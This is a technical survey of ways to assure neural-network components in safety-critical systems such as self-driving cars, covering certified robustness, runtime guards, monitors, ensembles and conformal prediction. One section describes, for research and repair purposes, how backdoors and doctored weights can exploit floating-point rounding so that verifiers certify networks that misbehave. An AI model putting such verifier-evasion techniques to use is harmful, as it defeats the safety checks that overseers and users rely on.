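*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) is the standard source for the certified radius of a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that a base classifier predicts most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. No perturbation with an L2 norm smaller than this radius can change the smoothed classifier's prediction. The radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the probability of the most likely class under noise, q is an upper bound on the probability of any other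 class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

Since nobody can compute p exactly, the software estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit, which caps the radius. If all of 10,000 noisy copies give the same answer, the 99.9 percent lower limit on p is 0.9993, and r is 0.80. A hundred times as many copies would raise r only to about 1.09. More noise also enlarges the radius, but it makes the images harder to recognise.

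A car that processes ten images a second, with 10,000 copies of each, would have to run the network 100,000 times a second, although it could run the copies in parallel. The guarantee is also statistical. At 99.9 percent confidence per image, up to one certificate every 100 seconds could be wrong on average, a far higher rate than one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

### What a certificate proves

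The certified radius of 0.58 covers only small changes to an image. Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so turning one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1, which is outside the radius. A common image size for classifiers, 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, has 150,528 values. An attacker who changes them all equally exceeds the radius once each value changes by more than 0.58 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0015, or about 0.4 of one brightness level out of 255. Such a change would not necessarily fool the classifier, but the certificate offers no protection against it.

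Some researchers replace the ball with a region that better represents a real disturbance. The indoor classifier in the table had to withstand camera movement, but over distances as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The example car moves 1.39 metres between images, about 139,000 times that smallest distance. Another set of competition problems uses a second network, trained to distort handwritten digits by slanting them. Tools had to determine whether a classifier handles every image this network can produce within given limits, and the winning tool settled all 72 problems. These proofs are relevant only to the extent that the distorting network is realistic, and a convincing network for rain on a lens at night would need its own validation programme.

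Cullen and colleagues have a more basic objection. Researchers usually present a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but it measures the distance to the nearest change of answer, so it protects the current answer even when that answer is wrong. The pedestrian under the umbrella scores 0.3, and a verifier might prove that no small change to the image would raise that score to 0.5, which would certify the missed detection. A detector that always returns an empty list is perfectly robust, so all its answers would be certified.

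An image altered by an attacker can have a certificate too, so a car cannot use certificates to rule out tampering with the scene. Certificates can even help an attacker by revealing where not to search, and Cullen and colleagues recommend showing them only to trusted users. They conclude that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may encourage "security theater", in which a firm relaxes other precautions because its model has a guarantee.

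They acknowledge the obvious reply that partial protection is better than none. That reply is stronger in laboratory tests than in a moving car, because developers know the correct label for every test image. They can therefore count the images that the network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly. This count gives the certified accuracy, a meaningful lower bound on accuracy for those images and that kind of change. On CIFAR-10, the two networks with ordinary accuracies of 83.5 and 57.2 percent had certified accuracies of 66.0 and 35.5 percent. The car has no labels to compare with, so the objection applies in full to any certificate it computes while driving.

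Certified robustness also varies sharply between training runs. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 99.5 percent with a standard deviation of 0.06 points, but at one size of disturbance the verifier certified an average of 54 percent of the test images, with a standard deviation of 29 points. Some networks may simply have been harder to verify, because the tool had five minutes per image and any image it failed to certify counted against the network. Either way, a developer who retrains a detector has to repeat the verification and may get a very different result. Choosing the best of several seeds did not reliably help. On a second task, recognising frost in pictures of Mars, a network's certified robustness on one half of the test images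 was sometimes only weakly correlated with its certified robustness on the other half.

### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Most verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the installed network rounds, and its result can depend on the order of operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this difference to build backdoors. They gave a digit classifier extra neurons whose sums varied with the numerical precision or the order of addition, and this variation switched the network's behaviour. One version classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11 percent at another. All the verifiers they tested missed this backdoor. All also missed the hardest of the three backdoors that depended on the order of addition, although that one did not activate in any of the eight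 computing environments they tried.

Somebody had to plant those neurons, which leaves open how much the problem matters for an honestly trained network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier whose own code had been proved correct. The certifier first bounds how fast the network's output can change. Let m be the margin by which the winning class leads a rival, and L the most that this margin can change per unit of change in the input. The certifier accepts an image if, for every rival,

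m > L × ε.

In three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes smaller than about two millionths, which are too small to matter. A search of the test images found none at the usual sizes. Murray then deliberately altered the digit network by adding a huge constant inside it and subtracting the constant's effect at the end. The two cancel almost perfectly in exact arithmetic but leave large errors in rounded arithmetic. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false, as were at least 7.9 percent of the certificates for a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network.

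For an honest developer, rounding errors are a small threat compared with the difference between the mathematical ball of inputs that a certificate covers and real road conditions. But they are a serious threat to anyone who buys a network from a supplier they do not fully trust and relies on a certificate to check it.

Murray's repair adds a term to the test. If D bounds how far rounding can shift the margins, for the image itself and for every input within ε of it, the certifier requires

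m − D > L × ε.

The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and took only milliseconds per image. It certified slightly fewer images on most of the normally trained networks, with a larger drop on CIFAR-10. It correctly certified nothing on the doctored networks. The proof assumes standard rounding and does not yet cover the specialised kernels and low-precision accelerators that many deployed systems use.

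Other repairs start from the program or the hardware. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats the network as C code and checks it with program verifiers that account for rounding. Murray reports that the paper's largest networks have 170,000 weights and that the verifiers solve few of the problems. Szász and colleagues expect a sound verifier to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, preferably a deterministic one with a known order of operations. That order is often undocumented, but in *Hawkeye* (2026), Badash, Boneh and colleagues worked it out for three generations of Nvidia GPUs by running carefully chosen test sums, and they can now reproduce the GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. A verifier could build on such a model, though Hawkeye only replays computations and does not prove anything about robustness.

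*TAO* (2025) allows for differences between machines and checks whether each operation's result lies within a calculated tolerance. This preserves speed but leaves near-ties undecided. For a car with one known chip, integer arithmetic may be the simplest option, since it already makes small networks repeatable. Szász and colleagues mention the closely related fixed-point arithmetic as a way to obtain sound proofs, because its rounding errors have a known limit.

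## Guards, fallbacks and operating limits

Even a sound proof about a pedestrian detector covers only the disturbances that engineers specify, and they will not specify everything that can change how a pedestrian looks, such as every kind of umbrella. Engineers can improve the detector until it is reliable enough to depend on, or they can assume that it will sometimes fail and design the rest of the car to stay safe when it does.

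Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "trustworthiness perspective" for trying to assure the detector itself. In their "dependability perspective", the safety argument relies little or not at all on the detector. Engineers instead put a guard around it, a separate component that checks the learned detector at run time and can override it.

The case for guards is that engineers can understand a small conventional program well enough to assure it, which nobody can yet do with a large network. A guard lets engineers make their strongest claims about a part they can analyse. They have long treated bought-in software of uncertain origin in much the same way.

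One reason to assure the detector is that simple guards perceive little and act late. A better detector could notice a hazard early enough for the car to slow gently, whereas a guard would brake hard at the last moment. The National Academies committee wants learned components redesigned to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome such work but do not think that careful training and testing can yet show that failures are rare enough. They conclude that both perspectives are needed, because a guard for a car must also perceive the road. They place real designs on a spectrum according to how much each relies on the learned part for safety.

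### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known pattern for a guard is Simplex. Engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers safely on critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The system normally runs on a complex controller that performs well but hasn't been verified. A simple, verified controller stands by, and a decision module switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The simple controller doesn't need to match the complex one's performance. In a car, it only needs to be able to stop, as long as stopping is safe.

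The difficult part is deciding when to switch. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety limits, and recoverable if the simple controller can take over and keep the system safe from then on. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian one metre away has not hit anybody, so its state may be admissible, but no longer recoverable. The decision module has to switch before the car reaches such a state, with a margin for whatever could happen before the next check.

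Suppose that the example car has a guard that measures the distance to the nearest object in its path and can apply the brakes. (The car's figures are invented throughout.) As before, the car needs 18 metres to stop from 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s². The guard checks ten times a second. Between checks, the car travels 1.4 metres, and if the planner is accelerating at 3 m/s², the higher speed adds another 0.7 metres to the stopping distance. The guard must therefore brake once a stationary object is closer than

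18 + 1.4 + 0.7 ≈ 20 metres.

This boundary is the car's safe envelope. It protects somebody who steps out from behind a van ten metres ahead only if the car is already travelling below about 34 km/h.

A more elaborate guard can compute every position the car might reach in the next few moments. In the 2022 reachability study, the guard switches controllers if any of those positions overlaps with an obstacle or a position another vehicle might reach.

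The backup can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, it is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). Engineers usually verify the backup in advance, but Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that run-time checks can replace this step. For example, a car could store a complete stopping manoeuvre that it has already checked, and accept a new command only if it can find a safe stop to follow that command. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented collisions.

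The decision module also has to return control to the complex controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be safe and stable before this happens. A car that returned control as soon as it was more than 20 metres from the obstacle might brake, release and brake again all the way to it.

### Operating limits and how a car leaves them

The braking calculation assumes a road on which the car can slow at 7 m/s². Assumptions like this belong in the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. For the example car, those conditions might be the mapped streets of one city, speeds up to 50 km/h and nothing worse than light rain.

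Narrower operating limits can make a guard much easier to build. A conventional navigation system can keep an unmanned aircraft inside a permitted block of airspace, whatever the learned software on board does. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an autonomous shuttle bus could run on an isolated track, where it would not need sophisticated perception.

The car must also recognise when it is leaving its domain. It can check some limits with a map and a speedometer, but it may need a learned component to recognise fog or heavy rain, and that component will make mistakes. The National Academies committee recommends "surrounding" the domain with examples of every way to leave it, and training a classifier on them. Developers must then choose a setting that catches nearly every exit without too many false alarms. They cannot check before deployment whether their examples represent the exits that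 will occur in use.

A fallback is the simpler or safer behaviour that follows, and it need not be an immediate stop. Suppose heavy rain reduces the car's braking to 4 m/s² and its reliable obstacle detection to 20 metres. The car would need 28 metres to stop at 50 km/h, but only 19 at 40 km/h. It can therefore slow down and look for a safe place to pull over, stopping in its lane only if it can do neither. Even inside the domain, the committee recommends that the car slow down if its vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. Approaching slowly also gives the system a better view.

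A guard can have a narrower operating domain than the car. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, give the example of automatic emergency braking for "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". They call this restricted domain a micro-ODD, and think engineers could provide strong assurance for a simple radar-based braking system within it. A different guard could cover city traffic, with a selector to switch between the two. The selector would probably need machine learning, but recognising the type of road is much easier than finding every pedestrian. The selector would still introduce a way to fail, because a wrong choice could turn off the guard the car needs.

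### What a guard is worth

Suppose that the detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, where a miss means that it finds the person too late for the car to stop. If a guard catches 99 percent of these misses in time, the remaining rate is

10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶,

or one in a million encounters. A fleet with a million encounters a year would have one miss instead of 100.

The guard's 99 percent catch rate must hold for the pedestrians whom the detector misses. A guard that catches 99 percent of all pedestrians may catch a much smaller share of those. Suppose that 1 in 100 encounters happens in heavy rain, but that 90 of the detector's 100 misses a year do. If the guard fails in 20 percent of encounters in heavy rain and 0.8 percent of the others, it still catches about 99 percent of all pedestrians. But it will fail to catch 18 of the 90 pedestrians whom the detector misses in the rain,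 leaving the fleet with about 18 misses a year.

This can happen even if the detector and guard share no code. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that some demands are intrinsically harder than others, so when one channel fails, the demand is more likely to be a hard one and the other channel is more likely to fail too. Experiments with separately developed programs have confirmed that engineers can't assume failures are independent. Redundancy can still help a great deal, as it does in this example, but multiplying the two failure rates exaggerates the benefit.

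A guard also sometimes stops the car when nothing is there. If the fleet drives 10 million kilometres a year and the guard raises one false alarm per 1,000 kilometres, the cars will make 10,000 needless stops, or about 100 for every pedestrian the guard saves after a missed detection. To achieve even that rate at an average of 25 km/h and ten checks a second, the guard can raise only one false alarm in 1.4 million checks.

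The next table assumes that half of all misses and one in 10,000 needless stops injure somebody, and that the guard catches 99 percent of the misses.

| Guard's false alarms | Needless stops a year | Injuries from misses | Injuries from needless stops | Total injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| One per 1,000 km | 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| One per 100 km | 100,000 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
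| One per 10 km | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 100.5 |

With one false alarm every 10 kilometres, the guard does more harm than good. Designers therefore have a reason to suppress alarms, but doing so can also be dangerous. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate component monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms.

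### A guard that may be perfect

If a guard is very simple, engineers may be able to avoid the problem of independence. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it would never suffer a critical failure, however long it operated. They assume that an assessor can give a probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Either channel can make the system safe, so the system fails only if both fail. A perfect channel never fails, so a system failure requires the simple channel to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Imperfection is a property of the whole channel and not of a particular demand, so knowing that the simple channel is imperfect gives no information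 about whether the complex one will fail this time. It follows that

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

With p_A = 10⁻⁴ and p_B = 0.01, the bound is again one in a million. The 1 percent is now the assessed probability that the guard's design is imperfect, not the share of missed pedestrians it fails to catch. Heavy rain makes no difference to a perfect guard, and the calculation already assumes that an imperfect one is useless whenever the detector fails. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended this work to a "quasi-perfect" simple channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

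The idea arose from the assessment of the Sizewell B reactor. Its main protection system had to meet the target of 10⁻³ failures per demand. That system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to plausibly claim that it is perfect. The backup is hard-wired, does much less and does not depend on software. Either system can shut down the reactor.

In practice, assessors know neither probability exactly, and the same mistake may affect both channels, for example if the engineers misunderstood what the system had to do. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such common causes. Using 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for the complex channel and 10⁻² for the simple one's imperfection, they get

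10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

With the same allowance, the example car's bound rises from 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Common causes account for most of the new bound, so a better detector would hardly lower it.

If engineers give the detector no credit, p_A is 1 and, under the bound, the system's failure probability could be as high as 1 percent. They must therefore either be almost certain that the guard is perfect or give the detector some credit. That credit can be modest, since 30,000 representative failure-free demands would support the claim of 10⁻⁴ for the detector with 95 percent confidence.

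Perfection also depends on checking the right property. In 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 reset part of the aircraft's electronics, and the main instrument displays went blank for a while as the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its designers had required, so proving its code correct would not have prevented the problem.

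### When the guard has to perceive pedestrians

The braking rule uses the distance to the nearest object in the car's path. If the guard takes this distance from the detector's list and the detector has missed a pedestrian, the guard will approve driving through a lane that appears empty. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of several proposed guards, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which checks a car's actions but relies on the same picture of the road as the planner. Giving the guard its own neural network would provide another chance to find the pedestrian, but nobody could plausibly call that network perfect, and it may miss the same people as the detector.

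Another sensor and a simpler question can avoid some of this difficulty. *Perception Simplex* (2022) adds a safety layer that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and a conventional algorithm. This layer determines only whether an obstacle is present, not what it is. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives the condition under which detection is guaranteed: an obstacle at distance x must have a height y of at least

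y = kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The guaranteed distance also determines how fast the car can safely travel. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 metres, and ignoring the time between checks, the example car's limits would be:

| Height of obstacle | Guaranteed detection distance | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 40 metres | 78 km/h |
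| 0.6 metres | 20 metres | 53 km/h |
| 0.3 metres | 5 metres | 23 km/h |

The guard treats any sufficiently tall object as an obstacle, so it does not need to recognise a person under an umbrella. But someone lying in the road might be only 0.3 metres high, and the guarantee would cover that person only at low speed. The guard also cannot distinguish a person from an empty cardboard box, and its only response to either is to bring the car to a full stop.

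Checking for an obstacle avoids classification errors, but not all perception errors. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then repeatedly switched her classification between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and never determined where she was going. A guard that treated her only as an object would not have needed to classify her, but it would still have had to predict that she was about to enter the car's lane, or wait until she was in it.

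Forward collisions are only one kind of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that used 37 categories for human drivers' crashes. They also cite tests in which existing emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. They give the counterargument that a last-second guard need not identify all these situations, because it can do little except brake or swerve. Such a guard would still have to detect the danger in time and choose the right response.

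A crude guard can be more tolerable if another layer sits between it and the main system. Nuclear power stations usually have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and an emergency shutdown system. The limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rarer, but the safety claim depends on the shutdown system. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for cars. If the main system identifies a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, an emergency guard will detect an unidentified obstruction and brake hard. A safety system between the two, using different learned perception, could change lanes earlier and avoid the hard stop. This system needs only modest assurance, because it only has to reduce the number of emergency stops.

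The middle layer cannot provide strong assurance for hazards that the emergency guard does not cover. A conventional guard can support much of the safety argument for a large object already in the lane. But the car still depends on learned perception to slow down early enough when a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. The learned components themselves therefore need some assurance if the car is to drive at normal speeds among pedestrians.

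### When the component is a language model

A car's safe envelope can be expressed in distances and speeds, but no equivalent measurement shows whether a medical summary has left out something important. Bloomfield and Rushby report that OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper can add phrases that nobody spoke, which can put the wrong drugs in a patient's record. A conventional program could reject an impossible dose, but it could not tell from the text alone that the doctor had never mentioned a plausible drug.

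Developers often build protections into the language model itself. These can reduce harmful answers, but if the model misinterprets a request, the protections may rely on the same misinterpretation. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer external checks. They argue that language models fail because they have no explicit model of the world. The case for external checks holds even if this explanation is wrong, because nobody can establish a sufficiently low failure rate for the model alone.

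External checks work best when the output has a precise meaning. If a language model writes a program or a plan, a conventional tool may be able to verify it, however the model produced it. If the tool finds a counterexample, the model can use it to try again. But the tool checks only the specified properties, and it may be unable to analyse an unusual design. For a loan decision, a system can repeat the request with only the applicant's race changed and compare the answers. This can expose one kind of bias but cannot show that the decision was otherwise sound.

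For open-ended text, the checker will probably need AI too, which brings back the perception problem. Fixing each failure that users report may not help much either. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two systems that each fail once in a million demands. The first has 100 serious faults, each triggered once in 100 million demands, and the second has 100,000, each triggered once in 100 billion. After a billion demands, nearly all of the first system's faults will have appeared, but only about 1 percent of the second's, so fixing every fault seen so far would barely change the second system's failure rate.

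A language model has an advantage over a moving car because it can often withhold an answer without causing harm. The usual fallback is to pass the case to a person. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that human supervisors tend either to ignore automation or to trust it completely, so a reviewer may approve nearly everything and catch few of the model's mistakes.

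## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and combining diverse models

A system can pass a case to a person, or switch to a fallback, only if some signal marks the case as doubtful. A self-driving car, for example, has no correct answers to check against while it is driving, so the signal has to be indirect, such as a low confidence score, an input unlike the training images, or disagreement with another model.

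### Why the detector's own score is a poor warning

The pedestrian detector gives a score to each box it draws. When it misses a person completely, it draws no box, so there is no low score to serve as a warning.

High scores are also weak evidence. The last step of a typical network computes a weighted sum z of its internal values and converts it to a score, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training raises z for the people in the training images and lowers it for everything else in them. It does not pull z towards zero for objects that appear in none of those images, so a strange object can produce z = 6, a score of 0.998.

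In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested confidence as a warning signal for a lidar-based detector on recorded drives. The lower a frame's highest confidence score, the more suspicious they considered the frame. Given one frame with a missed road user and one without, this method rated the frame with the miss as more suspicious only 44 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. This is probably because crowded frames contain both more people to miss and more objects that receive a high score.

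Developers can calibrate the scores, which means rescaling them so that, for example, about 30 percent of boxes scoring 0.3 contain a person. The National Academies committee notes that this takes comparatively little data, provided the data closely resemble what the system will encounter in use. But rescaling normally leaves the boxes ranked in the same order, and it cannot add a box for a person the detector missed.

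### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

An out-of-distribution detector estimates how far an input lies from the training data. The simplest kind examines only the image. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for a network that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. They measured the brightness, saturation, disorder and amount of edges in every training image. Their monitor rejects a new image if any of these four values is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

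Other methods use the network's features, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, adapted three standard ones to a detector of people in general photographs:

- Nearest neighbours: store the features of the training images and measure the distance from a new image to the fifth-closest of them.
- Residuals: find the 100 directions in which the training features vary most, and measure how much of a new image's features lies outside those directions.
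- Correlations: record the range of correlations between features in training, and flag an image that falls outside it.

All three barely beat chance at picking out images in which the detector had missed a person, scoring 52 to 54 percent against a chance level of 50. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training images, so most of the misses had little to do with novelty. For example, a person half hidden behind a parked van is easy to miss even though such scenes are familiar.

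Detection methods can also miss inputs that are truly new. The National Academies committee explains that a network learns to represent only what its training task requires. If the detector never needed to represent what people hold above their heads, an umbrella may hardly change the features it computes, and any method that relies on those features will classify the image as familiar.

Zimmermann and colleagues did much better by training a monitor on labelled examples of the detector's misses. It compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a separately trained general-purpose vision model, and treats a mismatch as a warning. It scored 93 percent on the same comparison. They set it to reject about 5 percent of the images that the detector had handled correctly. In the images it accepted, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people, compared with 64.3 percent without a monitor.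 On unfamiliar material such as cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the improvement was only from 29.1 to 34.2 percent. (The paper's conclusion gives 85 percent for unfamiliar material too, but its own results contradict this.)

### Misses and false alarms in driving and landing

Yatbaz and colleagues also trained a monitor on the features of their lidar detector, using four successive frames at a time. In 15 percent of the 6,019 test frames, the detector missed at least one road user in the corridor up to 50 metres ahead. The table scales their results to 1,000 frames, about 153 of which contain a miss.

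| Share of frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Frames flagged correctly | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76 | 203 | 27% |
| 80% | 122 | 425 | 22% |
| 90% | 137 | 544 | 20% |
| 95% | 145 | 643 | 18% |

If frames were flagged at random, 15 percent of the flagged frames would contain misses. To catch 95 percent of the frames with misses, the monitor also has to flag 76 percent of the good frames. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an extra signal that takes little compute, not as a safety mechanism in its own right.

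The runway results are similar. By a strict standard, the network made an error on 20 percent of 2,212 synthetic test images. Dario and colleagues combined three monitors. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the operational design domain, the second was the image check described above, and the third checked for features outside the ranges typical of correct detections. Together they missed 52 percent of the errors and rejected 39 percent of the images that the network had handled correctly. The monitors were deliberately simple, and better ones may exist, but Dario and colleagues conclude that such losses of availability are too high for safety-critical use.

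A high catch rate can also be misleading. On images with heavy artificial noise, the image check caught every error because it rejected every image. On images with moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only about 16 percent of the errors.

The example car's emergency guard was allowed at most one false alarm in 1.4 million checks, so a monitor like these cannot be used to trigger hard stops. It could still slow the car slightly or save doubtful images for developers to label.

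### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) describes the usual method of training one design several times, from different starting weights or on different parts of the data, and combining the outputs by voting. Disagreement among the networks is a warning that the input may be unfamiliar. If five detectors give the same pedestrian scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 (invented, like all the example car's figures), the training images were evidently not enough to determine the score.

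This kind of doubt is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or from objects hidden from the camera, such as a child behind a van, and more images of the same kind will not remove it.

If all five detectors give the pedestrian a score of 0.05, they agree, so no alarm is raised. Retrained copies of a network give different outputs for many images, but copies trained on the same images also have the same gaps in their training data.

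### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent. It works with any network, but developers need labelled cases that they did not use in training.

To calibrate the example detector, they might collect n = 999 pedestrians and compute s = 1 − score for each, using the scores before the detector discards anything. If the detector produced no box for someone, s is 1. They then sort the values from smallest to largest and take the one at position

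k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For α = 0.01, k is 990. If the 990th value is 0.88, the label "person" stays in the set whenever the score is at least 0.12.

The developers do the same for places where nobody was standing. Suppose this keeps the label "nobody" for scores up to 0.4. A score of 0.9 then gives the set {person}, and a score of 0.05 gives {nobody}. The pedestrian under the umbrella, who scored 0.3, gets both labels. The ordinary threshold of 0.5 would have discarded the box, but the set shows that the detector cannot rule out a person.

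The guarantee for a new pedestrian is

P("person" is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

If the new pedestrian and the 999 others come from the same source in random order, the newcomer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set omits "person" only if the newcomer is among the ten worst, which has a chance of at most 10 in 1,000. This guarantee holds even if the network is poor. But if the network produces no box for ten of the 999 pedestrians, the 990th value is 1 and every set includes "person", even on an empty road, which makes the sets useless as a warning.

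The 99 percent is an average over pedestrians and over the calibration sets the developers could have collected, so it does not necessarily apply to the particular pedestrian in front of the car. If one pedestrian in 100 uses a wheelchair, the method could miss every wheelchair user and nobody else and still meet the guarantee. Developers can calibrate separately for wheelchair users and adopt the lower threshold, but they can do this only for groups they have thought of. They also need at least 99 people from each group for a 1 percent error rate, and at least 9,999 for an error rate of one in 10,000. With exactly 9,999, the threshold depends entirely on the single worst case, which may be a labelling mistake.

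The guarantee also assumes that new cases and calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Repeated images of the same people violate this assumption, and so does rain if the calibration set was collected in dry weather. The car could then miss far more than 1 percent of pedestrians, and the method would give no warning. The National Academies committee mentions methods that update the calibration during use, but these generally need feedback on which earlier answers were right.

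Dario and colleagues classify both ensembles and conformal prediction as uncertainty-based monitors, but they tested neither, so their runway results do not show how well either would work.

### Why independently written programs fail together

Engineers tried to make software reliable by combining diverse programs long before they used neural networks. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system takes the majority's answer. If each program failed once in 1,000 demands and the failures were independent, two given programs would fail together once in a million demands.

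*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

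In the Knight and Leveson experiment on N-version programming, six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together. In questionnaires, the students who wrote the programs named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of these critics of inaccuracy.

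Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already put the reason, that some inputs are harder than others, into mathematical form. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that arise in use, the probability of a joint failure is

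E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input would be the square of the mean difficulty, where an input's difficulty is the probability that a program fails on it. The actual probability is higher by the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input that can arise is equally difficult. In practice, programs therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams that write them never communicate.

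Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, that each model fails on 10 percent of those, and that no model ever fails on the rest. Each model fails once in 1,000 inputs, since 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Both fail with probability

0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000, and not once in a million. The squared mean contributes 0.000001 and the variance the other 0.000099. Once one model has failed, the input must be a hard one, so the other has a 10 percent chance of failing too. The second model therefore catches 90 percent of the first one's failures, which is valuable but much less than the 99.9 percent that independence would imply.

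Majority voting can make failure more likely. If each of three models independently has a 60 percent chance of failing on an input, at least two of them will fail about 65 percent of the time.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that programs fail independently when the required reliability is very high. Demonstrating a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes as long as demonstrating the same rate for a single program.

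### How much separately trained models have in common

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator, counting both missed objects and false boxes as errors. Two members of the YOLO family, a popular line of fast detectors, shared errors on 14.5 percent of objects. If their errors were independent, their individual error rates would imply at most 3.6 percent. Pairing two detectors with different designs, FCOS and SSD, reduced shared errors to 7.1 percent, still above the maximum of 3.9 percent expected under independence.

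Five detectors of different designs still shared errors on 4.4 percent of objects. This figure understates the problem because the total used to calculate it includes every model's own false boxes. When five cameras mounted up to 60 centimetres from the centre all fed the same network, the shared error rate was 9.7 percent. Detection quality also depends on how the system combines the answers. When all five designs had to agree on a box, the usual overall score for detection quality was 0.41, lower than the 0.52 of the first detector alone.

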